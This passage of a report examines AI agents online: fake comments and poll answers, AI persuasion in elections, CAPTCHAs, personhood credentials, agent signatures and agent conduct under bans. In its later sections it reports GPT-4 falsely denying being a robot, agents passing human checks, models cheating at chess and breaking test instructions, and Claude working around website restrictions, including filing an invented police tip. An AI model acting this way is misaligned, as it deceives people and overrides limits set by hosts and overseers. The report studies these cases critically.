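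Agencies are supposed to weigh the reasons in comments, so in principle a million copies of one argument count as one argument. Mass submissions still take up staff time, make real comments harder to find and can attribute views to people who never agreed to them. Regulations.gov, the comment site that most federal agencies share, has since added a CAPTCHA, a test meant to stop automated submissions. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, recommended in 2021 that agencies consider using software to group identical comments, and that they let people disown comments sent in their names.

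Grouping similar comments works poorly against AI, which can word each one differently. In 2019 a Harvard student, Max Weiss, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments for a federal consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of the 1,810 the agency received. He later asked people to tell these comments from human ones, and they did no better than chance. Weiss told the agency what he had done and withdrew the comments.

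A ban on AI-written comments would be hard to enforce and would hurt people who have something useful to say but write badly. An agency can instead judge each comment by what it adds, whoever drafted it, and punish people who use false names. Petitions are different because the number of signatures matters. Petition sites have to verify that each signer is a distinct person, and personhood credentials might help them do so.

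### AI answers to opinion polls

Officials also learn what the public thinks from opinion polls, many of which pay people to answer questions online. The political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI respondent that kept to an invented life story and cost about five cents per survey. He reported in 2025 that it passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, the trick questions that pollsters use to catch bots and careless people.

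Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 fake responses would have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 presidential election. So few would have been enough because the race was close. In a poll of 1,600 people that splits 808 to 792, 17 fake responses can put the trailing candidate ahead for 85 cents. A careful reader would call the poll a tie either way, but a headline about who is ahead can still influence donors and volunteers. A few hundred fake responses would distort the result well beyond the usual margin of error.

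Pollsters can defend against AI agents by inviting people at randomly chosen postal addresses instead of admitting anyone who signs up online. This costs more, and an invited person could still have an agent answer the survey, but one operator could no longer easily submit hundreds of responses.

### How well AI persuades

Campaigners don't need a vote or equal standing. For example, companies and charities campaign, and voters are entitled to hear them. The case for restricting AI in campaigning depends on whether it deceives people or drowns out everyone else.

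In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues measured how well AI persuades by having 76,977 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 AI models. The most persuasive setup moved people's opinions by an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by 26 points among those who had disagreed at the start. The models persuaded mostly by making many factual claims, and the settings that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point.

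Lin and colleagues, in *Nature*, tested AI on real elections:

| Election | Participants | Movement towards the AI's candidate among the other side's voters |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 3.9 points for Harris, 1.5 for Trump |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | About 10 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | About 10 points |

The American effects are measured on a 100-point scale of support, so the larger one, 3.9 points, doesn't mean that 3.9% of voters switched. It was still roughly four times the effect that earlier studies had found for television-style adverts.

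The people in both studies had agreed to take part and knew they were talking to an AI, but most people who receive a campaign's text message will ignore it. Suppose a campaign texts a million voters, 2% have a real conversation, and one in 25 of those changes their vote. The campaign gains 800 votes, which could decide a close local race but would rarely decide a statewide one.

Coordinated AI accounts that pose as unconnected people are a different danger. Schroeder and colleagues warned in *Science* in January 2026 that one operator could run thousands of these accounts, each with its own memory and personality, and make a fringe opinion look popular. A voter can reject an argument from a campaign's chatbot, but she has no easy way to check whether fake accounts have misled her about what her neighbours think. The warning is a forecast, and nobody has yet measured the effect of such accounts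 on an election.

### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns used AI widely in the November 2026 US midterm elections. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes agents that text voters, hold thousands of conversations a day, record people's concerns and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used them even though he called himself "personally pretty against AI". The company Convos starts such conversations by sending mass texts for campaigns, using models trained on a candidate's own material (Deseret News, 2026). *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* (Bayar, 2026) warns that chatbots may give voters false information or make promises that the campaign doesn't endorse, as Zhadan's dating program did when it promised flowers.

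Spending on AI-generated adverts grew even faster. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that the $187 million was over 3,000 times the amount spent in the 2024 elections, so the 2024 amount was at most about $60,000. Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the adverts. But in a survey of campaign consultants cited in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, only 15% said that generating creative content had been a valuable use of AI, although 59% used it at least weekly.

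None of this shows that AI changed an election result. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026), written two weeks after the vote, still lists AI's effectiveness as an open question.

### Disclosure laws and free speech

California's bot-disclosure law, in force since July 2019, makes it illegal to use a bot online to deceive people in the state in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The law applies only if the operator intended to mislead them about the bot's artificial identity. Operators are not liable if they clearly disclose the bot.

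The law requires intent, which is hard to prove, and it may not treat an account as a bot if a person approves most of its messages. It also defines "online" in terms of public websites and apps, so it may not cover text messages, which campaigns now use heavily.

Later laws mostly concern business. Since 2024, Utah has required some companies to disclose that a chatbot is AI if a customer asks, and in 2025 Maine passed a law against chatbots that mislead consumers into thinking they are human. The European Union's AI Act is broader. From August 2026, it requires developers to design AI systems that talk to people so that those people know they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious. According to Dale Leal's *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026), the United States has no federal regulation of AI in politics.

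American lawmakers would struggle to go much further, because the First Amendment gives political speech its strongest protection. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-generated content about candidates. The Supreme Court has protected anonymous campaign leaflets, although it has upheld rules that make political advertisers identify themselves. Requiring AI agents to disclose that they are AI seems easier to defend than banning them, since disclosure doesn't block the message or reveal who sent it.

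Enforcement could still threaten people's anonymity. An early draft of California's law would have made platforms investigate accounts that users reported as bots. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that human users might have to reveal their identities to prove they weren't bots. The final law dropped this requirement.

Disclosure also offers voters limited protection. Participants in the *Science* and *Nature* experiments knew they were talking to an AI, and it persuaded them anyway. Voters who know from a label that they are dealing with an AI can still believe its false claims.

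### What AI companies allow

AI companies can restrict political uses of AI more than governments can, because the First Amendment doesn't bind them. In 2024, OpenAI barred the use of its models for political campaigning. Under that rule, it cut off VIC, a chatbot that Victor Miller had entered in the mayoral race in Cheyenne, Wyoming. Miller soon had another version running.

In 2024, Anthropic prohibited all political campaigning and lobbying with its products, according to its *U.S. elections readiness* (2024). In 2025 it decided that this blanket ban also blocked legitimate policy research, civic education and political writing, so its *Usage policy update* narrowed the ban to uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters.

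Anthropic's ban on targeting individual voters ended on 12 November 2026, nine days after the US midterms. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company removed a rule against "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". A campaign could now presumably give Claude a list of voters and ask for a different message to each. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* still forbids false election information, fake personas, attempts to suppress turnout, and mass messages to voters that hide their artificial origin. It also requires chatbots that talk to the public to disclose that they are AI, either at the start of each session or in the product itself.

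The *Science* experiment suggests that tailoring messages will make campaigns only slightly more persuasive, since it added less than a point. But the experiment didn't test what happens when a campaign promises lower spending to one voter and a new hospital to the next. Opponents can't answer these promises as they would a television advert, because the conversations are private. Campaigns could address this by publishing their chatbots' instructions and samples of their messages, but neither Anthropic's policy nor California's law requires them to.

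An AI company's rules also bind only its own customers. A campaign that dislikes those rules can download a free model and run it on its own computers, where no AI company can see what the campaign sends to voters.

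## Proving that a participant is human and identifying agents

A petition site needs to know how many people have signed, and an online shop needs to know which orders came from an agent with a security flaw. Hosts can get this kind of information by having people prove that they are human or by having agents identify themselves.

### CAPTCHAs

The oldest proof of being human online is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. The first ones, in the early 2000s, showed distorted letters that the programs of the time couldn't read. As programs improved, sites switched to asking users which photographs contained a bus, and later to small logic games.

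AI can now solve many CAPTCHAs. In May 2025, *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) reported that people solved 93.3% of a set of modern CAPTCHAs and that every AI model tested did much worse. Less than a year later, *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo et al., 2026) reported that leading models solved one of the simpler types every time and a harder one 80% to 90% of the time. *HLL* (Song, Su et al., 2026) tested eight models on ten types. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 90%, and four models always read distorted text correctly. Scores fell on cluttered pages, and again when the test checked how the agent had reached its answer. Agents may therefore do worse on real sites, although AI companies have released stronger models since.

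Designers can still invent puzzles that current agents fail. Liu and colleagues created 27 new types of puzzle, which people solved nearly every time and agents solved less than 10% of the time. They argue that a puzzle has critically failed if agents solve it even 50% of the time, because a single success lets the agent in.

Puzzles that stop machines without also stopping people are getting harder to find. *GestaltBench* (2026) tested people and AI models on pictures with hidden objects, partly to see whether they would make good CAPTCHAs. On one type, people got 69% right and AI got 47%. A site that used this type and allowed three independent attempts would admit 97% of people and 85% of agents. On another type, the best model got 88% right and people got 71%.

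Even before AI could solve CAPTCHAs, bot operators could pay people to solve them. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) puts the price at a fraction of a cent per CAPTCHA. At half a cent, the ticket broker Key Investment Group could have got its 13,000 Ticketmaster accounts past one CAPTCHA each for $65. CAPTCHAs still deter people who would make less per account than a solved CAPTCHA costs, such as some spammers, but they do little to deter a broker who can make a $90 profit on a concert ticket.

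### Personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues thought that AI could not pass as a person offline or forge advanced cryptography, and they propose a personhood credential that relies on both limits.

1. An issuer, such as a government, checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials. It might examine her passport, meet her or scan her eyes.
2. The issuer gives her one credential, which she keeps on her phone.
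3. When she joins a website, her phone sends it a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of cryptography that shows she holds a valid credential without showing which one.
4. The website checks that nobody has already used this credential to join, and opens an account.

The fourth step seems to conflict with the third, because the website has to recognise a credential that it never sees. In one common design, the phone holds a long secret number and calculates

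code = *H*(secret, website)

where *H* is a function that always gives the same result for the same inputs but that nobody can feasibly run backwards. The phone sends the code along with a proof that it came from a valid credential. If she tries to join the same website again, her phone produces the same code, and the website refuses. On a different website, her code is completely different, so the two sites can't tell that they have the same visitor. The issuer doesn't know her secret, so it can't trace her either, even if it shares its records with both sites.

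This prevents websites from tracking her through the credential, but they can still track her through her browser or an email address that she gives to more than one of them.

A website can also use credentials to make its bans last. A banned poker bot's owner can open another account with someone else's details, but if the site required a credential, he would need another person's credential for each new account. Wrongful bans would do more harm, though. A chess player whose account Chess.com wrongly closes can now quietly open another, but he couldn't if the site had put his credential on a blocklist. Sites that use credentials to enforce bans need better appeals than most have now.

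Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single government or company can shut someone out of the internet. But each person could then hold a credential from each issuer. If a ticket seller accepts five issuers, 13,000 accounts would require at least 2,600 people. Recruiting that many people is still far harder than buying 13,000 phone numbers.

The Canadian province of British Columbia already issues something similar. Adler and colleagues suggest that other governments could build on driving licences and passports.

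### World ID

The largest working example is World ID, which Tools for Humanity developed. Sam Altman co-founded the company and runs OpenAI, where several of the people who wrote *Personhood credentials* worked. The paper says, however, that it doesn't endorse World ID.

To enrol, a person looks into a metal sphere called the Orb, which photographs their eyes and turns the pattern of each iris into a numerical code. If the code doesn't match anyone already enrolled, they receive a credential on their phone. The project had 6 million sign-ups by July 2024 and reported about 17 million verified people by the end of 2025.

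World ID uses irises because it has to compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled, and faces are not distinctive enough for that, particularly those of identical twins. If a system mistakenly matches two different people once in a billion comparisons, a newcomer compared with 17 million others has a 1.7% chance of being wrongly rejected. With a billion people enrolled, mistaken matches would have to be about a thousand times rarer to keep that chance down to 0.1%.

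Tinder's test in Japan was one of the first large consumer uses of World's credentials. In October 2026, World launched tools for banks that combine these credentials with verification of AI agents and checks that a live person is in front of the camera, according to *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026).

World has faced action from data protection authorities for most of its existence. In March 2024, Spain's authority ordered it to stop collecting data. That December, Bavaria's authority, which supervises the company in the European Union, ordered it to give people a proper way to have their iris codes deleted. In January 2025, Brazil's authority stopped it from paying people in cryptocurrency for scans, because the money might lead poor people to consent to scans they would otherwise refuse. Later that year, a Kenyan court ordered it to delete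 Kenyans' biometric data. Adler and colleagues note that some authorities later lifted their restrictions.

Deletion is difficult for any issuer that recognises people by their bodies. If World erases every trace of someone's iris, she can come back and get a second credential, but if it keeps something to prevent this, it still holds biometric data about a person who has asked to leave. World says it deletes the photographs by default and splits each iris code into encrypted fragments that separate organisations hold. This makes theft much less likely, but the fragments must still be usable for recognising her.

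Other identity companies have had similar trouble. *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Spain's data protection authority fined the British company Yoti €950,000 over biometric data. Yoti stopped offering its identity app there, though the app could return if an appeal succeeds.

Checking identity documents also creates a risk that stored copies will leak. McConvey (2026) reports in *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web* that criminals offered more than 170 million scans of identity documents for sale in September 2026, allegedly from a company called IDScan.net. A personhood credential would reduce this risk because one issuer would check the document once, so dozens of websites wouldn't each keep a copy.

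### A person behind the account

Like a dating app's face check, a personhood credential shows that an account belongs to a person, but not that the person is the one using it. Adler and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of someone who hands his only verified dating account to an AI agent and directs it to run a romance scam. They argue that he will do less damage with one account than with hundreds.

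People can also lend or sell their credentials. In the earlier example of a ticket lottery, each false entry was worth $18 to a broker on average. If every entry required a different person's credential, the broker would need 10,000 people to make 10,000 entries. He would still expect to make $80,000 if he paid each of them $10, but he would expect to lose money if they wanted $20. He would also have to recruit all 10,000 without any of them reporting him, and replace anyone whose credential the seller blocked.

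Issuers can make lending credentials harder by having them expire quickly or by periodically asking holders to prove their identity again. A site could also require a face check before every purchase. But this is tiresome for honest users, and an agent could still do everything before and after the check.

Credentials therefore suit hosts that want to count people, such as those running a ticket lottery or a petition, and meet most of their needs. They add almost nothing to an exam, because the university already knows how many students it has.

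Credentials could also help agents gain access. Adler and colleagues suggest that an agent could use one to show that it acts for a real person without naming them. This would help a fan whose agent looks like part of a broker's operation because it shares an internet address with thousands of others. The ticket seller could limit each credential to four tickets, whether a person or an agent presented it.

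### How an agent signature works

A program can put any text in its user-agent string, as Comet did, but an agent signature is much harder to fake. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the main proposal, known as Web Bot Auth.

The company that runs the agent creates a pair of linked keys, keeps the private key secret, and publishes the public key at a fixed web address. Whenever the agent requests a page, it uses the private key to sign a short text that includes the name of the website it is visiting, the address of the public key, and the times when the signature was made and when it expires. The website fetches the public key, which it can store for later visits, and uses it to check that the signature came from someone with the private key.

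The website then applies its own rule. A shop might let the agent search but not buy, while a university might block it from quizzes. Either could limit how many requests one company's agents can make, or suspend them all if researchers found a security flaw.

Someone who intercepts a signature may be able to reuse it until it expires. If the signature covers only the website's name, it will work for any page on that site. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. The internet company Cloudflare recommends about a minute, according to the blog post *web-bot-auth*.

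Meunier and Major state that a valid signature does not show whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) adds that it does not show that an AI model is involved, since an ordinary script can use the same key.

The signature also identifies the company, not the user. Meunier and Major advise against giving each user their own key, because websites could use it to track that person. They leave it to later standards to show that a user has delegated a task. An agent with only a signature would therefore not fully meet Fradkin and Imas's condition that it identify itself as acting for a particular user. A personhood credential could also show a shop that each agent acts for a different person, without revealing their names.

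### Who has adopted agent signatures

Web Bot Auth builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a general method for signing web requests published in February 2024 by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. Web Bot Auth is still a draft. According to *web-bot-auth*, the IETF's working group was due to submit its specifications for approval by the end of April 2026, but the 1 September version was still a working-group document.

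Companies are already using the method, although the standard is not final. Cloudflare, which protects a large share of the world's websites, checks the signatures and runs a programme for recognising signed agents. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests since 2025, and Amazon offers signing to developers who run agents on its cloud browser. Visa based its system for shopping agents on the same method. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google, so the draft has support both from companies that check signatures and from companies that run agents.

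This adoption mostly covers agents that run on their makers' own servers. Agents like Comet's, which work through a browser on the user's computer, are harder to cover. The browser would need either a private key, which a determined user could copy, or a way to have the company's servers sign each request. The company would also have to tell the agent's requests from the user's and sign only the agent's.

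### Agents that do not sign

Agents with a reason to hide will not sign. Meunier and Major say their method is for "honest clients that want to be recognised", and that agents that don't want to identify themselves should use something else. A signature would let a course website easily block an agent, so a company that sells quiz-taking to students has no reason to provide one, even if Blackboard asks for it.

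On the open web, honest agents' signatures don't expose the agents that don't sign, because people don't sign their requests either. As Meunier and Major point out, a missing signature doesn't show whether the sender is a person or a machine. This differs from the case in a well-known economic argument, where sellers with good products can prove their quality, so buyers assume the worst about any seller who offers no proof. Adler and colleagues apply that argument to agents backed by personhood credentials, but it doesn't work for signatures on the open web.

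A website could close this gap by admitting only visitors who present either a signature or a personhood credential. A dishonest agent would then need to borrow a person's credential, which its user would usually be happy to lend. The site would also lock out people without a credential, including most of its current customers.

A website has to detect unsigned agents from their behaviour. Xu and Li recorded 720 visits to shopping sites by twelve people, six kinds of ordinary bot and three kinds of AI agent. Software using 40 features of each visit classified an average of 95.8% of visits correctly. That accuracy is impressive, but the study included only three kinds of agent, and none had any reason to imitate a person.

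An error rate of 4.2% is also too high for automatic blocking. Suppose the rate is the same for people and agents, and agents make 1% of a million visits. The software would flag 9,580 visits by agents and 41,580 by people, so 81% of the flagged visits would be human. A site could reasonably ask flagged visitors for further proof, but should not ban them.

Another approach is to question the visitor. *CAPTA* (2026) describes a challenge that looks like a CAPTCHA but reveals which AI model is behind an agent. In one test with 28 combinations of agents and models, every agent completed the challenge without asking its user. The paper warns that agents could learn to refuse or give misleading answers, and suggests mixing in real CAPTCHAs so that agents can't tell the two apart.

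### Comparison with supervised rooms and controlled devices

Exam boards and chess organisers use older methods, either bringing people into a supervised room or taking control of the device, as Chess.com does with Proctor.

| Method | What it shows | Cost to the host | Privacy | Who may be shut out | Resistance to delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | Someone or something solved a puzzle | Very low | Good, unless it also tracks behaviour | Some disabled people | Very low |
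| Personhood credential | A distinct person enrolled | Low for the site, high for the issuer | Good towards sites, but the issuer may see a passport or iris | People without documents or access to an issuer | Low, but limits the number of accounts |
| Agent signature | Which company's key signed the request | Low | Good for users, since it names only the company | No people, since only agents sign | None if the agent doesn't sign |
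| Controlled device | What happened on one computer and in view of its cameras | Moderate | Poor, especially at home | People without a suitable computer or a private room | Fairly high, but can miss a second device |
| Supervised room | Who was present and what they did | High | Searches and identity checks, but only on the day | People who can't travel or have no identity document | High |

Only the last two methods involve watching the person while they take part, which makes delegation hardest. They also cost the most per use. If a supervisor earns $25 an hour and watches 25 candidates, a three-hour exam costs $3 per candidate in wages, not counting the room and travel. That is reasonable for a professional qualification but too much for a $10 purchase. A personhood credential may be expensive to issue, but its holder can then use it thousands of times for almost nothing.

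The methods also exclude different people. Adler and colleagues cite World Bank estimates that about 850 million people have no official identity document and that 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Credentials based on passports and test centres that require photo identification would both exclude the first group. World ID needs no documents, so a refugee who has lost hers could use it, but only if an Orb is nearby and she is willing to have her eyes scanned. A hostile government could also deny its critics credentials or keep the scanning equipment out of the country.

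Hosts can avoid much of this harm by making credentials optional where they can. Adler and colleagues suggest requiring them for additional features instead of basic access. A discussion site could let anyone post but label verified members. A ticket lottery can't do this, because the broker could submit unverified entries. It could instead accept several kinds of credential and let people without any enter in person at the box office, where one clerk could notice the same broker entering repeatedly.

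## How an AI agent should act where it is not allowed

Hosts would need much less of this enforcement if agents stopped whenever they found a rule banning them. Suppose a student tells an agent to finish a quiz, and the agent finds a notice on the course website that bans AI agents. It can take the quiz anyway, refuse, or explain the ban to the student. Its choice depends largely on how its developer trained it, and three large developers have published rules relevant to that choice.

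### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior". The October 2025 version, *Model Spec* (2025), has some "root-level" rules that nobody can override and many defaults that developers or users can change. It describes the risk that a model could be "misled by a third party", for example by malicious instructions hidden in a website. Models should therefore treat text on a web page as information, not as orders. But a notice that bans agents is also text on a web page, so a model has to take it seriously without treating it as a command.

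The Spec's rule against lying mainly protects the user, who can also ask the model to play a human character. Models must also obey the law, but breaking a website's terms is often legal. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers from using its services for academic dishonesty. A student who cheats this way is responsible for breaking the rule, but the rule doesn't ensure that the model will refuse to help her.

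Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgement than on fixed rules, but it includes a few protections that businesses using Claude can't remove. One of them, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, is that Claude must "never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know". A chess opponent or a dating match isn't a user, but the constitution also asks Claude to basically never lie to anyone it deals with. If Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests.

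The constitution also tells Claude that when it is stuck on a long task, it should be suspicious of its own reasoning if it concludes that a safeguard doesn't apply and that conclusion would let it finish. Reporting that the task can't be done is much better than getting around the safeguard. A ban on agents is a good example, because an agent can nearly always find some argument that the ban was meant for other programs.

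Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own MAI models in September 2026. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the draft bars them from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) adds that a model must fail at its task if succeeding would meaningfully violate the code. This clause protects Microsoft's code, which gives web content no authority by default, much as OpenAI's Spec does, so it does not create a duty to obey websites. But the draft leaves contracts and services' own policies in force, so a customer who has accepted a site's terms must still follow them.

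Microsoft wasn't yet using the draft to train models when it opened the consultation. Hennis notes that a revised version is meant to guide development from 2027.

### Legal duties to disclose

The law also restricts AI that passes for a person. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required developers to design AI systems intended to interact directly with people so that those people are informed, by their first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI. The duty does not apply if this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. A company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

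The Act's duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI works well for a customer-service chatbot but less well for an agent that acts for its user. The user already knows that the agent is an AI, and when it takes a quiz or buys a kettle, it mostly deals with a website, not a person. On a dating app there is a person to inform, but the developer could argue that it built a general assistant and never intended it to chat with strangers. The user probably has no duty to inform anyone, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

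American laws have similar gaps. California's bot law covers sales and votes, so it doesn't protect a dating match. Since November 2025, New York has required AI companions to remind users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours as it continues, but this protects only those users. So an agent's developer still mostly determines whether it is honest with its user's opponents, matches and sellers.

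### The user's tool or an honest representative

One view is that an agent is the user's tool and owes the host nothing more than the user does. This fits Pattison and colleagues' comparison of an agent to a browser, and the Ninth Circuit's holding that the shopper, rather than Perplexity, was probably accessing Amazon's computers. Perplexity takes the same view of a website's robots.txt file. According to its documentation, the program that fetches pages for users generally ignores the file because a person asked for the page.

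People who hold this view worry about giving hosts too much power. If every agent obeyed every notice, a company could block its customers' agents by adding one line to its terms, and would have little reason to keep the ban narrow.

The other view is that an agent owes honesty and restraint to everyone it deals with. A lawyer works for her client but may not lie to the other side. Unlike a browser, which makes no statements of its own, an agent may have to answer when someone asks whether it is a person. A developer that trains a model to evade rules also makes that choice for millions of users at once, whereas a dishonest human assistant misleads a few people.

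The two views agree about many cases. A student owes her university her own work, so an agent shouldn't take her exam even if its only duties are hers. Using software doesn't entitle a ticket broker to buy four thousand tickets when the limit is four. On both views, the agent should also tell the user about the rule, since she is the one who could lose her account.

Views differ on whether an AI agent must follow rules that restrict it but not its user. Suppose a shop lets a customer buy a kettle herself but forbids her agent to buy it for her. On one view, the agent is only her tool and may buy the kettle anyway. On the other, it owes the shop honesty and restraint, so it must disclose that it is an AI agent and leave if the shop turns it away.

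The second view is more convincing about lying than about access. A duty not to lie is little burden to honest users, because they can answer truthfully for themselves. But users could lose a lot if their agents had to obey every notice, especially users who can't easily use a website without help. An agent can therefore have a firm rule against passing as human and a more flexible one about where it may go.

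### How agents have behaved

The best-known lie by an AI about being human appears in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. In a test before its release, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for small jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it said no and claimed to have a vision impairment. Lies like this make it harder for people to believe blind users who really do need help with CAPTCHAs.

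In July 2025, Ars Technica reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent had ticked a box labelled "Verify you are human" while converting a video for a user. The agent wrote that this step was "necessary to prove I'm not a bot". Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and it seems to have treated the box as another step in converting the video. A site that checks agent signatures could still have recognised the agent, but the tick would have misled a site that relied on the box.

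Models that play a professional can also fail to mention that they are AI. In *Self-Transparency Failures in Expert-Persona LLMs* (2025), Diep gave 16 openly available models roles such as financial adviser and neurosurgeon, then asked about the source of their expertise. When first asked, the financial advisers disclosed that they were AI about 31% of the time and the neurosurgeons only 3.5%. Diep didn't ask directly whether the models were human, so a low rate shows that they didn't volunteer that they were AI, not that they flatly denied it.

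Some models also cheat at contests when they are losing. Time reported in February 2025 that Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, had told several models to beat a strong chess engine. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its games and DeepSeek's R1 in 11%. Their developers have since replaced both models, so these rates are weak evidence of how today's agents behave.

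*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so a model could pass only by breaking the instructions. In one version of the benchmark, GPT-5 did this 54% of the time. The rate fell to 9% when it could stop and flag the problem for a person. Models may therefore sometimes break rules because they have no other acceptable way to end a task.

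The evidence on exams is mostly demonstrations, like those by Anna Mills and the physics instructor, in which agents did the work. These show that agents can take graded tests without refusing, but not how often they would do so.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour on real websites and servers. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it shouldn't have, reached data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own page-fetching tool. In most cases, it met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies.

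Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that Claude submitted an invented tip through a police department's form. In another case, Claude searched a state agency's database without paying the fee. These restrictions applied to people as well as machines, so Claude should have stopped even if an agent owes a host no more than its user does.

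Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed earlier. But Rijo points out that the company investigated itself and did not say how many incidents it found, how many transcripts it reviewed or what share of runs were affected. It is therefore unclear whether Claude did this in one run in ten or one in a million. Anthropic switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring software reliably catches such behaviour. Anthropic says the software blocked every case in the report.

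Researchers could measure obedience by building copies of a course website, a chess site and a shop. Some copies would clearly ban agents, some would have vague rules and some would have none. Researchers would count how often each agent stopped, asked or carried on. They would need many trials, because an agent that breaks 3% of clear bans has about a 5% chance of passing a hundred trials without a mistake. If people sent that agent to a million sites a day that clearly ban agents, it would break about 30,000 bans daily.

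### A procedure for agents

An agent could combine the firm rule against lying with the flexible rule about access in five steps.

1. Look for a rule before starting, in the host's terms, the contest rules or the instructions for the assignment.
2. Work out what the rule protects and who would be hurt if the agent broke it.
3. Stop if the rule clearly covers the action or if going ahead would wrong other participants. Ask the user if the rule is unclear or she could do the forbidden step herself.
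4. Tell the user what the rule is, what the agent has already done and what she can do instead.
5. Never pass as human, whether by answering a question falsely, ticking a box on its own initiative or using a false browser name.

The agent should check whether agents are allowed before it starts a task, because stopping halfway can leave the user worse off than not starting. If an agent books a flight and then discovers that the hotel's website bans agents, the traveller may have a flight but no room.

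In the first step, the agent also has to guard against hidden instructions. It can do this by letting a website's text narrow what it does on that site but never add to its tasks. It should usually comply if a page tells agents to leave, but ignore a page that tells them to forward their users' emails. Someone could still abuse this rule, for example a seller who writes "AI agents may not buy this product" in a review of a rival's kettle, so the agent should check that the notice comes from the host.

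An agent can also ask too often. A shopper whose agent interrupts her at each of thirty shops will soon approve every request without reading it. The agent could ask once per host, remember the answer, and ask again only before actions that matter, such as spending money or submitting work under her name.

The fourth step doesn't require the agent to report its user to the host. People would have good reason to distrust software that informed on them for asking. A student who asks for help with a quiz and accepts a refusal has done nothing wrong. But if the agent has misled someone, it should tell the user and help correct the false impression. Anthropic notified each agency involved after finding Claude's actions on government websites.

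### Two games of chess

An agent should refuse to choose moves for a user in a live rated game on Chess.com. The rule against this is clear and protects the opponent, who agreed to play a person of a certain rating. The agent should refuse even if the user says the opponent is cheating too, because the site does not accept that excuse. If the user asks during the game, the agent should answer immediately, since the user's clock is running. It can offer to analyse the game afterwards or find the user an opponent on a site that labels its bots.

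In a correspondence game under the International Correspondence Chess Federation, the same user may consult engines, so the agent can analyse the position and recommend a move. The federation still requires players to decide their own moves, so the agent should show him the options and let him choose, instead of running his account for six months. Chess.com bans engines in its Daily games, which look much the same, so the agent shouldn't suggest moves there. The agent therefore needs to know the rules of the particular organiser, because a general rule that correspondence chess allows computers would mislead it.

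### A graded quiz

An AI agent shouldn't answer the questions on a student's graded quiz or submit it for them, because a false result harms classmates and anyone who later relies on the grade. The agent can explain the topic, write practice questions and mark the student's answers to them.

The agent may not know whether the quiz counts toward a grade. Points, a deadline and a limit on attempts suggest that it does. If the student says it is only for practice and nothing on the page suggests otherwise, the agent can reasonably believe her. It will sometimes help a student who is lying, but assuming that every student is lying would make it useless for revision.

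If a blind student asks the agent to read the questions aloud and enter the answers she dictates, she is still taking the quiz herself. The agent shouldn't add hints. It should also suggest that she get the arrangement approved, because the university may otherwise mistake the agent's clicks for cheating.

### A purchase on eBay

eBay bans unapproved buying agents, so an agent without its permission shouldn't press the final button. It can tell the shopper about the ban and give her the name of the item so that she can find and buy it herself, which costs her a minute or two.

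eBay's wording leaves it unclear whether the agent may search listings for her, so the cautious answer is to search elsewhere, or to use an agent that eBay has approved. If the shopper replies that she accepts the risk to her account, that settles only part of the problem. She can risk her own account, but she can't consent on eBay's behalf to an agent that calls itself Chrome.

If an agent had no more obligation to eBay than the shopper does, it would buy the item. In this case, following the procedure means the shopper gives up some convenience for a rule that may not benefit her.

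### A disabled user's dating profile

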